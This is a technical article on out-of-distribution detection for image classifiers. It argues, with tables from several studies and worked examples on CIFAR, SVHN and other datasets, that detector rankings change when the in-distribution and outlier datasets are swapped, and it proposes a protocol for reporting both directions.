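The ranking of methods often changes when the datasets are swapped, which a table with only one direction can't show. Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 detectors with MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 13 did better than MSP in one direction but worse in the other. Benchmarks rarely include both directions, and those that do often average the results with those for other outlier sets.

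### How many pairs do benchmarks reverse?

Most OOD benchmarks fix a few ID datasets and list several outlier datasets under each. *OpenOOD v1.5*, for example, lists six under CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near outliers, and MNIST, SVHN, Places365 and a set of textures as far ones. We counted each combination of an ID dataset and an outlier dataset as one directed test, and then looked for pairs that appear in both directions:

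| Benchmark or study | ID datasets | Directed tests | Pairs in both directions | Tests that run one way only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenOOD* | 4 | 25 | 2 | 21 |
| *OpenOOD v1.5* | 4 | 22 | 1 | 20 |
| Tajwar and colleagues | 3 | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| Rouzoumka and colleagues | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 |

The first version of OpenOOD used MNIST as an ID dataset, so it tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 in both directions, as it did CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Version 1.5 dropped MNIST as an ID dataset and added a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which left the CIFAR pair as the only one tested in both directions. SVHN is an outlier set for both CIFAR datasets but never the ID dataset, so the benchmark includes CIFAR-10→SVHN, the test that made the likelihood failure famous, but not SVHN→CIFAR-10.

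Newer benchmarks for specialised images follow the same format. The medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD has three ID datasets (tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans), and none serves as an outlier set for another. ICONIC-444, a collection of industrial inspection images, has four ID tasks, including almonds and wheat. The near outliers for each task are the collection's other food images, pooled into one set. Wheat is therefore probably among the outliers for almonds and vice versa, but the pooled score doesn't isolate that pair.

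Krumpl and colleagues add more distant outliers to the medical benchmark, so the tissue slides (MIDOG) and the surgical video (PhaKIR) are now tested against each other in both directions. However, they report each direction only as part of an average with three other outlier sets, so readers can't calculate the gap between the two directions.

### What the averages hide

*OpenOOD v1.5* also reports its main results as averages, one for the near outliers and one for the far outliers of each ID dataset. The near-outlier average for CIFAR-100 combines the scores for CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100→Tiny ImageNet, which readers can see separately only in an online spreadsheet.

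The separate scores in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison show why this matters. Here are the AUROCs for MSP and the nearest-neighbour detector, along with our averages over the two near outlier sets:

| Detector | CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | Near average, CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | Near average, CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 89.9% | 90.8% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| MSP | 87.2% | 88.0% | 78.5% | 80.3% |

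Nearest neighbours has the better average for both ID datasets, but on the swapped pair it does better in one direction and slightly worse in the other.

Averaging over more outlier sets can hide a larger weakness. PRISM, Krumpl and colleagues' detector, has the highest average of the 23 detectors whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is ID. These averages cover eight outlier sets, including tissue slides and industrial images, which PRISM detects almost perfectly when CIFAR-10 is ID and nearly as well when CIFAR-100 is. On the CIFAR pair alone, PRISM ranks fifth in one direction and nineteenth in the other.

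### How the ranking changes after the swap

Other detectors' results, like PRISM's, change a lot when the two datasets are swapped. The table includes GEN, which uses the spread of the class probabilities instead of just the highest one, and SCALE and ASH-s, which modify the network's activations before calculating a score.

| Detector | Rank on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | Rank on CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
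| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 10 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 3 | 12 |
| PRISM | 5 | 19 |
| GEN | 7 | 1 |
| MSP | 10 | 7 |
| SCALE | 19 | 2 |
| ASH-s | 22 | 5 |

Nine detectors beat MSP on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 and six beat it on the reverse, but only GEN beats it on both. Someone who used results from only one direction to choose a replacement for MSP would therefore most likely pick a detector that does worse than MSP in the other.

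The top five detectors on CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 are within 0.11 points of each other, so their exact order means little. But of the 13 detectors that do better than MSP in one direction and worse in the other, nine differ from it by at least half a point in both. For comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that the standard deviation of MSP's near-OOD average across training runs is 0.25 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.11 for CIFAR-100.

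We also calculated how well the two rankings agree across all 23 detectors. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, depends strongly on what changes:

| First test | Second test | What changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10→Tiny ImageNet | Outliers only | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10→Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100→Tiny ImageNet | ID dataset only | 0.58 |
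| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | Both, by swapping | 0.17 |

Adding Tiny ImageNet to a table that already has CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 gives almost no new information about which detector is better, while adding the reverse direction gives much more. The middle row suggests that much of the change in ranking comes from the new ID dataset, so a test with a different ID dataset could reveal some of it without an exact swap. The similarity of the outliers also matters, and distant ones, such as digits, would probably change the ranking more than Tiny ImageNet does.

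### Different directions, different winners

A table with only one direction can leave out that the better method changes when the datasets are swapped. With full training data and no tuning on outliers, Tajwar and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score beat MSP on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, by 89.7% to 86.7%, but lost on CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10, by 75.3% to 78.1%. It also beat MSP in all four tests between SVHN and the CIFAR datasets.

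Suppose one paper reports CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10→SVHN and CIFAR-100→SVHN, which are standard tests in OpenOOD v1.5, and another reports the same three pairs reversed. The table below shows the average AUROC each paper would get. It also includes ODIN and POD. POD, which comes from the same study, measures the average distance from an image's features to those of 20 training images in the closest class.

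| Method | Usual directions | Reversed | Average of all six | Lowest of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 75.3% |
| POD | 89.2% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 76.0% |
| ODIN | 87.5% | 90.0% | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| MSP | 87.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 78.1% |

Mahalanobis would rank best of the four methods in the first paper and worst in the second. Across all six tests, it has the highest average score and the lowest worst-case score. A tester who cares about typical performance might choose it, while one who needs to avoid bad failures might prefer ODIN or MSP. Every method scores lowest on CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10, so leaving out that test would hide the worst case for all four.

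There are eight ways to choose one direction for each of the three pairs. Mahalanobis has a higher average than MSP in six of them and a lower average in the other two, and the difference (Mahalanobis minus MSP) ranges from −0.6 to +3.7 points. *OpenOOD* criticizes some papers for reporting only the datasets on which their methods do well. Choosing which direction to report can also favor a method, even when no dataset is left out.

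Running many tests doesn't necessarily solve this. Mahalanobis beats MSP on 14 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 tests. It loses only when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset and the outliers come from CIFAR-10 or STL-10, which have nearly the same classes. If the study had used CIFAR-100 only to supply outliers, Mahalanobis would have won every test.

We calculated these averages and minimums ourselves, and variation between training runs limits what we can conclude from them. Tajwar and colleagues don't report how much their three runs varied. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the Mahalanobis score's near-OOD average has a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs when CIFAR-10 is ID, so its three-point lead on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 could be partly due to chance. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the standard deviation is 0.09, which makes its loss on the reverse test more convincing. Both standard deviations come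 from a different network, though, and the averages also include Tiny ImageNet.

The reversal between MSP and Mahalanobis also doesn't hold for every network. In Krumpl and colleagues' later comparison, plain Mahalanobis performs worse than MSP in both directions, while relative Mahalanobis performs better in one direction and worse in the other. The older result shows what testing only one direction can miss, but it doesn't establish a general rule about the two methods.

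### Tuning can help in only one direction

Tajwar and colleagues also tuned ODIN's settings using outliers. They tried a grid of settings on each pair of datasets and recorded the best result, so the tuned scores are best cases.

| Direction | ODIN with fixed settings | ODIN with the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| SVHN→CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Tuning gives a 15-point improvement in the first row and no benefit in the second, so a table with only one row would leave out this difference. Tuning also changes the directional gap from −14.3 points to +0.7. The best size for ODIN's perturbation of the input is 0.01 in the first direction and 0.0005 in the second, so a result in one direction gives little guidance on how to set up the detector for the other.

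### Good reasons to test only one direction

The best reason to report only one direction is that a deployed system usually has only one ID distribution. A food factory may need a detector that accepts almonds and flags foreign objects. It doesn't need one that does the reverse, so a poor score on the reverse task wouldn't make the detector less useful. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the general OOD problem may be too broad and recommend studying more specific settings, where methods may behave more consistently. Testing one direction is compatible with that recommendation if the setting determines which dataset is ID.

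Many outlier sets also can't easily serve as training data. NINCO, an outlier set for ImageNet, has 5,879 hand-picked images, compared with 1.2 million in ImageNet's training set. The versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN that Tajwar and colleagues used contain 10,000 test images each and no training images. A classifier also needs class labels, although a likelihood model doesn't. Sometimes the missing data exist elsewhere. *OpenOOD*, for example, trains classifiers on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet in a separate benchmark.

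Training is another obstacle, because every new ID dataset needs a new classifier. The 22 tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* use four ID datasets, and reversing every test would add at least nine more. For ImageNet-1K, the benchmark mostly relies on existing models, and it leaves out three training methods because they need too much computing power.

These reasons are much weaker for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which are small, labelled and already divided into training and test images. Neither direction matches an obvious real application, so usefulness isn't a strong reason to prefer CIFAR-10→SVHN. Researchers mainly use the pair to learn about methods, and the reverse direction is informative for that purpose.

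### Which claims does one direction support?

A test in one direction is enough to support a claim about a particular detector and ID dataset. For example, Tajwar and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10→SVHN supports the claim that MSP, with their classifier and training recipe, ranks a CIFAR-10 test image above an SVHN image 95.0% of the time. With enough runs, tests in that direction alone can also show that one method beats another for that ID dataset and those outliers.

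A high score in one direction doesn't establish that a method "separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN", because that claim doesn't specify which dataset is ID. Glow scores almost perfectly when SVHN is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD, but far worse than chance when the two are swapped. A low score in one direction also doesn't show that a method can't separate the datasets, since the same method may succeed when fitted to the other dataset.

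Showing that a method is better in general requires tests with several ID datasets, whether or not any pair is reversed. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, ASH has the highest far-OOD average on ImageNet-1K, 95.7%, against 85.2% for MSP. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ASH gets 78.5% and MSP gets 90.7%. These results refute the claim that ASH is always better, but the two tests use different images as well as different ID datasets. An exact swap uses the same two sets of test images in both directions, so harder images in one direction can't explain a change in the ranking. It still covers only two datasets, and a method that wins in both directions could lose on another pair.

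## How should a two-directional evaluation be designed and reported?

A test in both directions should change only what the swap requires, and the tester should make every other choice before seeing results on the test outliers. Existing protocols cover parts of this. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed OD-test, which uses a third dataset to set up the detector. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a form of cross-validation for OOD detection. Neither protocol requires testers to report both directions of a pair, and the OpenOOD benchmarks don't either. The protocol below combines existing practice with our own proposals for the swap.

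| Step | Existing practice | Our proposal for the swap |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | – | Decide in advance which directions it needs |
| Choose the datasets | Check for shared classes and faulty splits | Test every ordered pair, with the same images in both roles |
| Fix the training | Use the same network and budget throughout | Equalise the number of training images too |
| Tune the settings | Use outliers from a third dataset, or none | Use the same third dataset in both directions |
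| Balance the test sets | Use equally many ID images and outliers | Keep the same images after the swap |
| Repeat the runs | Vary the random seed and the data split | Calculate an interval for the directional gap |
| Publish the results | Report a score for each outlier set | Report every directed score |

### The claim and the datasets

A tester who writes the claim down first knows which directions to test and can't pick the more flattering one afterwards. In Tajwar and colleagues' results, the choice of direction alone could determine whether the Mahalanobis score or MSP had the higher average.

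We suggest choosing a set of datasets and testing every ordered pair, instead of starting from a list of pairs. Three datasets give six directed tests, and five give 20. The checks for shared classes and faulty splits come before any training.

Shafaei and colleagues found nine classes shared by CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they exclude these when comparing the two. Suppose each of the nine matches one Tiny ImageNet class, and the tester removes them only from the outliers. CIFAR-100→Tiny ImageNet then uses 100 ID classes and 191 outlier classes, while the reverse uses 200 and 91, so the two directions no longer compare the same images. Removing the shared classes from both datasets before training avoids this.

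### The same network and training

Small changes to a network can change which detector wins. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, compared seven detectors on three variants of the ResNet architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies were similar, between 92.9% and 94.5%. With SVHN as the outliers, each variant had a different winner, judged by the share of outliers caught while accepting 95% of ID images:

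| ResNet variant | Winning detector | Outliers caught by the winner | Outliers caught by the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mahalanobis | 53.7% | 40.1% |
| Second | Nearest neighbours | 57.6% | 18.7% |
| Third | Local density | 53.1% | 19.0% |

The training recipe matters as much. The energy score detected 62.2% of the SVHN images for a ResNet trained with random cropping and padding, but 3.7% for one trained with MixUp instead.

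The same study also has an example of two results that look like a swap but aren't one. It tests CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 with a ResNet and CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 with a MobileNet, a smaller architecture. MSP has an average precision of 83.8% in the first test and 75.7% in the second. It would be tempting to call this a gap of 8 points, but the network changed along with the datasets, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the swap. (Szyc and colleagues don't present it as a gap.)

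Tajwar and colleagues trained all methods for the same number of epochs, shortening the first stage for one method that needed a second. In their 12 directed tests, Rouzoumka and colleagues also matched the computation that each method uses per test image.

The two directions can still differ in how much training they involve, even with the same number of epochs. SVHN has more training images than CIFAR-10, so 200 epochs on SVHN involve 47% more weight updates. We suggest training on a random 50,000 SVHN images, which equalises both the number of images and the number of updates. Some differences would remain with other datasets, since CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class.

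Using the same training recipe for both datasets is sometimes a mistake. Shafaei and colleagues added mirrored copies of the training images for every dataset except MNIST, because a mirrored digit is usually no longer a digit. Exceptions like this are fine if the tester reports them.

### ODIN and the test outliers

ODIN is a good example of how tuning can change a directional gap. It starts from MSP and makes two changes. The first is to divide all the logits by a temperature $T$:

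$$S_T(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{\ell_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j(x)/T}}$$

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability is 93.6% at $T=1$, which is the ordinary MSP score, and 33.4% at $T=1000$. At high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit, so the two scores can rank images differently even when the network is the same.

The second change is to nudge every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, and then to score the altered image:

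$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\big)$$

This helps if the nudge raises the scores of ID images more than those of outliers.

Tajwar and colleagues' grid covered four temperatures and eleven values of $\varepsilon$, or 44 combinations. For the version without outliers, they fixed $T$ at 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ at 0. The table gives the AUROC of A→B followed by that of B→A, in per cent:

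| A→B | Training data | Fixed settings | Gap | Tuned on the test outliers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 100% | 81.2 / 95.5 | −14.3 | 96.2 / 95.5 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 10% | 52.8 / 92.8 | −40.0 | 82.7 / 94.2 | −11.5 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 100% | 95.7 / 95.9 | −0.2 | 95.7 / 96.0 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 10% | 55.5 / 93.2 | −37.7 | 93.5 / 94.9 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 100% | 85.6 / 78.5 | +7.1 | 85.8 / 78.5 | +7.3 |
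| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 10% | 79.0 / 62.0 | +17.0 | 79.1 / 62.1 | +17.0 |

Tuning removes most of every large gap involving SVHN but has almost no effect on the gaps between the two CIFAR datasets. A reader who saw only tuned scores would think that ODIN separates CIFAR-100 from SVHN equally well in both directions, which is true only for someone who already has examples of the outliers.

The settings don't carry over well, either. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the best $\varepsilon$ ranges from 0 for CIFAR-10 outliers to 0.01 for SVHN. On CIFAR-100→SVHN, the best value for the network trained on all the data works very badly for the one trained on a tenth of it, and vice versa.

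Tuning a detector on the test outliers should generally shrink the gap between the two directions, because each setting fitted to those outliers brings the detector a little closer to one built with full knowledge of both distributions, which would have no gap. A small gap after such tuning is therefore weak evidence about how the detector will perform on unknown outliers.

### Tuning on a third dataset

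OD-test prevents this by using three datasets. The tester trains the model on the source (ID) dataset, then uses a second dataset as example outliers to choose the threshold and any other settings. Finally, the tester measures accuracy on source test images and on outliers from a third dataset not used in the earlier steps. Shafaei and colleagues repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets, which gave 308 experiments per method.

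One of their methods was an ordinary classifier trained to tell the source dataset from the example outliers. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from the third dataset, where guessing would get 50%. If we swapped the first two datasets, the classifier would still be almost perfect, so its directional gap would be about zero even though it would detect any other outliers poorly.

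ODIN was the best method on the datasets with larger images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. Shafaei and colleagues report averages over many combinations rather than a score for each directed pair, so their results don't show how large the directional gaps were.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from having seen the test outliers' dataset. They used 11 networks trained on ImageNet with five outlier sets, and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100 with six outlier sets. They split every outlier set in half and fitted each detector twice:

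- In the usual protocol, the detector learns from one half of an outlier set and they test it on the other half.
- In the hold-out protocol, it learns from halves of all the other outlier sets, and they test it on the same images as before.

The test images are new to the detector in both cases, but the dataset they come from is new only under the hold-out protocol. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the two cases "inflation".

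| What the tester fits using outliers | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, hold-out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, hold-out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0 | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0 |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 0.5 | 82.3% | 80.8% | 1.5 |
| Weights for 13 scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 1.9 | 85.2% | 80.4% | 4.8 |
| Weights for all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 7.3 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 19.8 |

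With CIFAR-100, fitting weights for all the features seems to raise the AUROC by almost 14 points, but it lowers the AUROC by 6 points on an unfamiliar outlier set. The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, the same detector misses 5.0% of outliers in the usual protocol and 35.3% in the hold-out protocol.

Lee and Kang argue that the detector learns to recognise the dataset. Ordinary overfitting can't be the main cause, because the detector does well on new images from the same outlier set. To test their explanation, they gave a detector the distances from an image to every class mean, in two versions. One lists the distances in class order, so the detector can learn that a particular outlier set tends to lie near particular classes. The other sorts them from smallest to largest, which keeps the values but removes that information. On CIFAR-100,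 the inflation was 16.8 points with the class order and 6.8 points without it. On ImageNet, it was 8.3 and 3.1 points.

For a linear detector, they also derive how much separation the hold-out protocol loses:

$$\text{loss} = \|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ points from the centre of the ID data to the centre of the test outliers, measured in standard deviations, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and the average direction of the outliers used for fitting. If all outliers lie in the same direction, the loss is zero. On the ImageNet networks, this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

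We can apply Lee and Kang's formula to a swap, although they didn't swap any datasets. Let A, B and C be round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 3). The detector flags points that lie far from the ID centre in the direction of the outliers it was tuned on.

| Outliers used for tuning | A→B | B→A | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test outliers | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0 |
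| C | 93.3% | 50% | +43.3 |

When A is the in-distribution dataset, B and C both lie to its right, so a detector tuned on C also catches most of B. When B is the in-distribution dataset, C lies directly above it and A lies to its left, so tuning on C does not help detect A. Tuning on the test outliers would hide a 43-point gap.

The example also shows that the gap can depend on the third dataset. We therefore suggest tuning both directions on the same third dataset, naming it in the results, and repeating the test with another if possible. The alternative is to fix all settings in advance, as Tajwar and colleagues did for their main comparison.

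Tuning one constant on a third dataset seems safe. When Lee and Kang chose the constant on the validation outliers that OpenOOD designates, the inflation was within 0.02 points of zero on both benchmarks. Each benchmark also uses those outliers as one of its test sets, so the check isn't completely independent. The result might not hold for ODIN, which has two settings that interact.

### Balanced test sets

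Shafaei and colleagues trim their datasets so that both sides of each test are the same size, which keeps accuracy and average precision comparable between tests. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this means drawing 10,000 of SVHN's 26,032 test images and using the same 10,000 in both directions.

The random choice of outlier images has little effect on the results. When Szyc and colleagues repeated the selection many times, the standard deviation of the AUROC was between 0.1 and 0.3 points for all seven detectors, and the rankings barely changed.

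### How many runs?

The random seed used in training matters far more. Szyc and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Classification accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, but on CIFAR-10→SVHN the average precision of the nearest-neighbour detector varied by 44.5 points between its best and worst runs, compared with 4 points for MSP. The nearest-neighbour detector's rank among the seven detectors ranged from second to seventh. The ranking was steadier with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, where the energy score came first with every seed.

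More test images can't make up for this. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share measured on $m$ images is likely to be from its true value. With 95% probability, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2m}}$$

For 10,000 outliers and a fixed threshold, that is 1.4 percentage points. In Szyc and colleagues' runs, the share of SVHN images that one local-density detector flagged as outliers varied by 50 percentage points between seeds.

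The split into training and test images also matters. For a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the outliers, the average precision of the top logit varied by 23 points between splits. DCV-ROOD, short for dual cross-validation for robust OOD detection, varies the split systematically. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the ID images into five parts, each with the same proportions of all classes.
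2. Divide the outlier classes into five groups, keeping all images of a class together.
3. Train on four ID parts, and test on the fifth part together with one group of outlier classes.
4. Repeat until every part and every group has been used for testing once.

Keeping outlier classes together prevents detectors that train on example outliers from seeing the test classes in advance. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked the scheme against a larger reference set of experiments. At best, the scheme scored 9.86 out of 10 for finding the same statistically significant differences between methods.

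Their experiments include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions. Each test fold has 20 outlier classes when CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, but only two when CIFAR-10 does. The scores will probably vary more between folds in the second case, because two classes are a small sample. Any two of the five training sets also share three quarters of their images, so treating the folds as independent runs would make the results look more certain than they are.

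For a directional gap, we suggest at least five training runs per ID dataset, each with a new seed. If $s_{AB}$ and $s_{BA}$ are the standard deviations of the AUROC over $n$ runs in each direction, an approximate 95% interval for the gap $G$ is

$$G \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_{AB}^2 + s_{BA}^2}{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, using Welch's correction for unequal variances. Suppose five runs of A→B give 94.1, 95.0, 93.2, 95.6 and 94.6, and five runs of B→A give 96.0, 95.4, 96.3, 95.8 and 96.5. The means are 94.5 and 96.0, so the gap is −1.5 points. The standard deviations are 0.91 and 0.43, and $t$ is 2.48, which gives an interval from −2.6 to −0.4.

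Three runs are enough for only some detectors. If both directions have the same standard deviation $s$, the interval extends $2.27s$ to either side of the gap. With the CIFAR-10 standard deviations from *OpenOOD v1.5*, this would be about 0.6 points for MSP and 5.4 points for the Mahalanobis score.

This interval covers variation between training runs but treats the test images as fixed. To include variation from the choice of test images, the tester can resample both datasets' test images many times and recalculate both AUROCs each time. Both directions should use the same resampled images, since they share a test set.

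### Summarising the directed scores

The most complete summary is a matrix with one row per ID dataset and one column per outlier dataset. These are Tajwar and colleagues' results for ODIN with fixed settings and full training data:

| ID dataset | CIFAR-10 as outliers | CIFAR-100 as outliers | SVHN as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 85.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | – | 81.2% |
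| SVHN | 95.9% | 95.5% | – |

Here the whole row for CIFAR-100 is low, as it was with MSP. No single summary number would reveal this.

The mean of the six scores, 88.7%, fairly describes typical performance on these datasets but doesn't show that two of the scores are near 80%. The worst score, 78.5%, shows the weakness, but it depends on a single test. And it can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds datasets, so worst scores from different sets of datasets aren't comparable.

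The directional gap measures how much the direction matters, but not how good the detector is. A detector that guesses at random has a gap of zero. Averaging signed gaps over several pairs is misleading because each sign depends on which dataset the tester calls A. In the matrix above, the gaps are +7.1 for CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, −0.2 for CIFAR-10→SVHN and −14.3 for CIFAR-100→SVHN. Their average is −2.5, but it would be −7.2 if we had named the first pair the other way round. The average absolute gap is 7.2 points either way. The interval for a gap applies only to that pair of datasets and can't be used to predict the gap for another.

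### Inverted scores

Reversing the sign of a detector's score turns an AUROC of 5% into 95%. This isn't legitimate if the tester decides to do it after seeing the outliers, because the decision uses the labels that the detector is supposed to predict.

Reversing scores that fall below chance is especially misleading when measuring a directional gap. Kirichenko and colleagues' Glow model gets 5.5% on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 99.1% on the reverse. Reversing only the first score would change it to 94.5% and shrink the gap from 93.6 points to 4.6. It would also inflate results just below chance, turning 45% into 55%.

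Choosing the sign with a third dataset is legitimate but risky. Glow trained on CelebA scores 6.4% with SVHN as the outlier dataset and 69.1% with CIFAR-10. A tester who used SVHN to choose the sign would reverse it, and the CIFAR-10 score would fall to 30.9%. A two-sided test avoids this problem because the tester fixes its rule before seeing any outliers.

### A model results table

The following table uses invented numbers. The first row is the worked example from above.

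| Detector | A→B | B→A | Mean | Worst direction | Directional gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 94.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 95.3 | 94.5 | −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4) |
| Detector 2 | 97.8 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 94.5 | 91.2 | +6.6 (+4.6 to +8.6) |

*Caption: AUROC in per cent, as mean ± standard deviation over five training runs per ID dataset. Both directions use ResNet-18 with 50,000 training images and 200 epochs, and the same 10,000 test images from each dataset. We tuned both detectors on dataset C and used no images from the outlier dataset before testing. The directional gap is A→B minus B→A, and its interval covers variation between training runs only. Higher scores mean more like the ID dataset, and we reversed no signs after testing.*

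A paper that tests more than two datasets should add the full matrix for each detector. The results of individual runs can go in a supplementary file so others can calculate different summaries. If the paper also reports FPR95, the caption should specify which class is positive.

### Cost

Evaluating the second direction takes little compute for small classifiers. Lee and Kang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in 8 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and a much larger wide ResNet in 57 minutes. Five runs on each of two datasets of that size would take about 80 minutes for the ResNet-18 and 9.5 hours for the wide ResNet. One trained network can be tested on every outlier set, so the number of networks grows with the number of ID datasets, not the number of pairs. With three datasets and five runs on each, 15 networks cover all six directions.

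Generative models can take far more computing to train. Shafaei and colleagues report that the original training of PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 took five days on eight graphics cards. Ten such runs would take 400 card-days on that hardware, which dates from 2017 or earlier. A tester who can't do ten runs could do fewer and report the wider interval.

If there is only enough computing power for one more test, we'd run the reverse direction rather than add another similar outlier set, because reversing the direction changed the ranking far more in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison.

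### When a pair can't be reversed

If an outlier set lacks only class labels, the tester can still run the reverse direction with detectors that don't need labels, such as likelihood models.

We can also make a reversible pair by splitting one labelled dataset into two sets of classes. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues do this with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as kinds of fish. They pick the same share of classes from every group as outliers, so that the outliers aren't unrealistically easy to recognise. Their procedure rounds down, so a share of one half gives two classes per group, or 40 outlier classes and 60 ID classes. For a fair swap, we'd take two outlier classes from ten groups and three from the other ten, which gives 50 classes on each side.

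If neither option works, the tester can at least keep the outliers fixed and change the ID dataset. The matrix should show the missing direction as an empty cell with the reason, and the mean and worst score should include only pairs tested in both directions. Otherwise a method could look better just because its harder direction could not be run.
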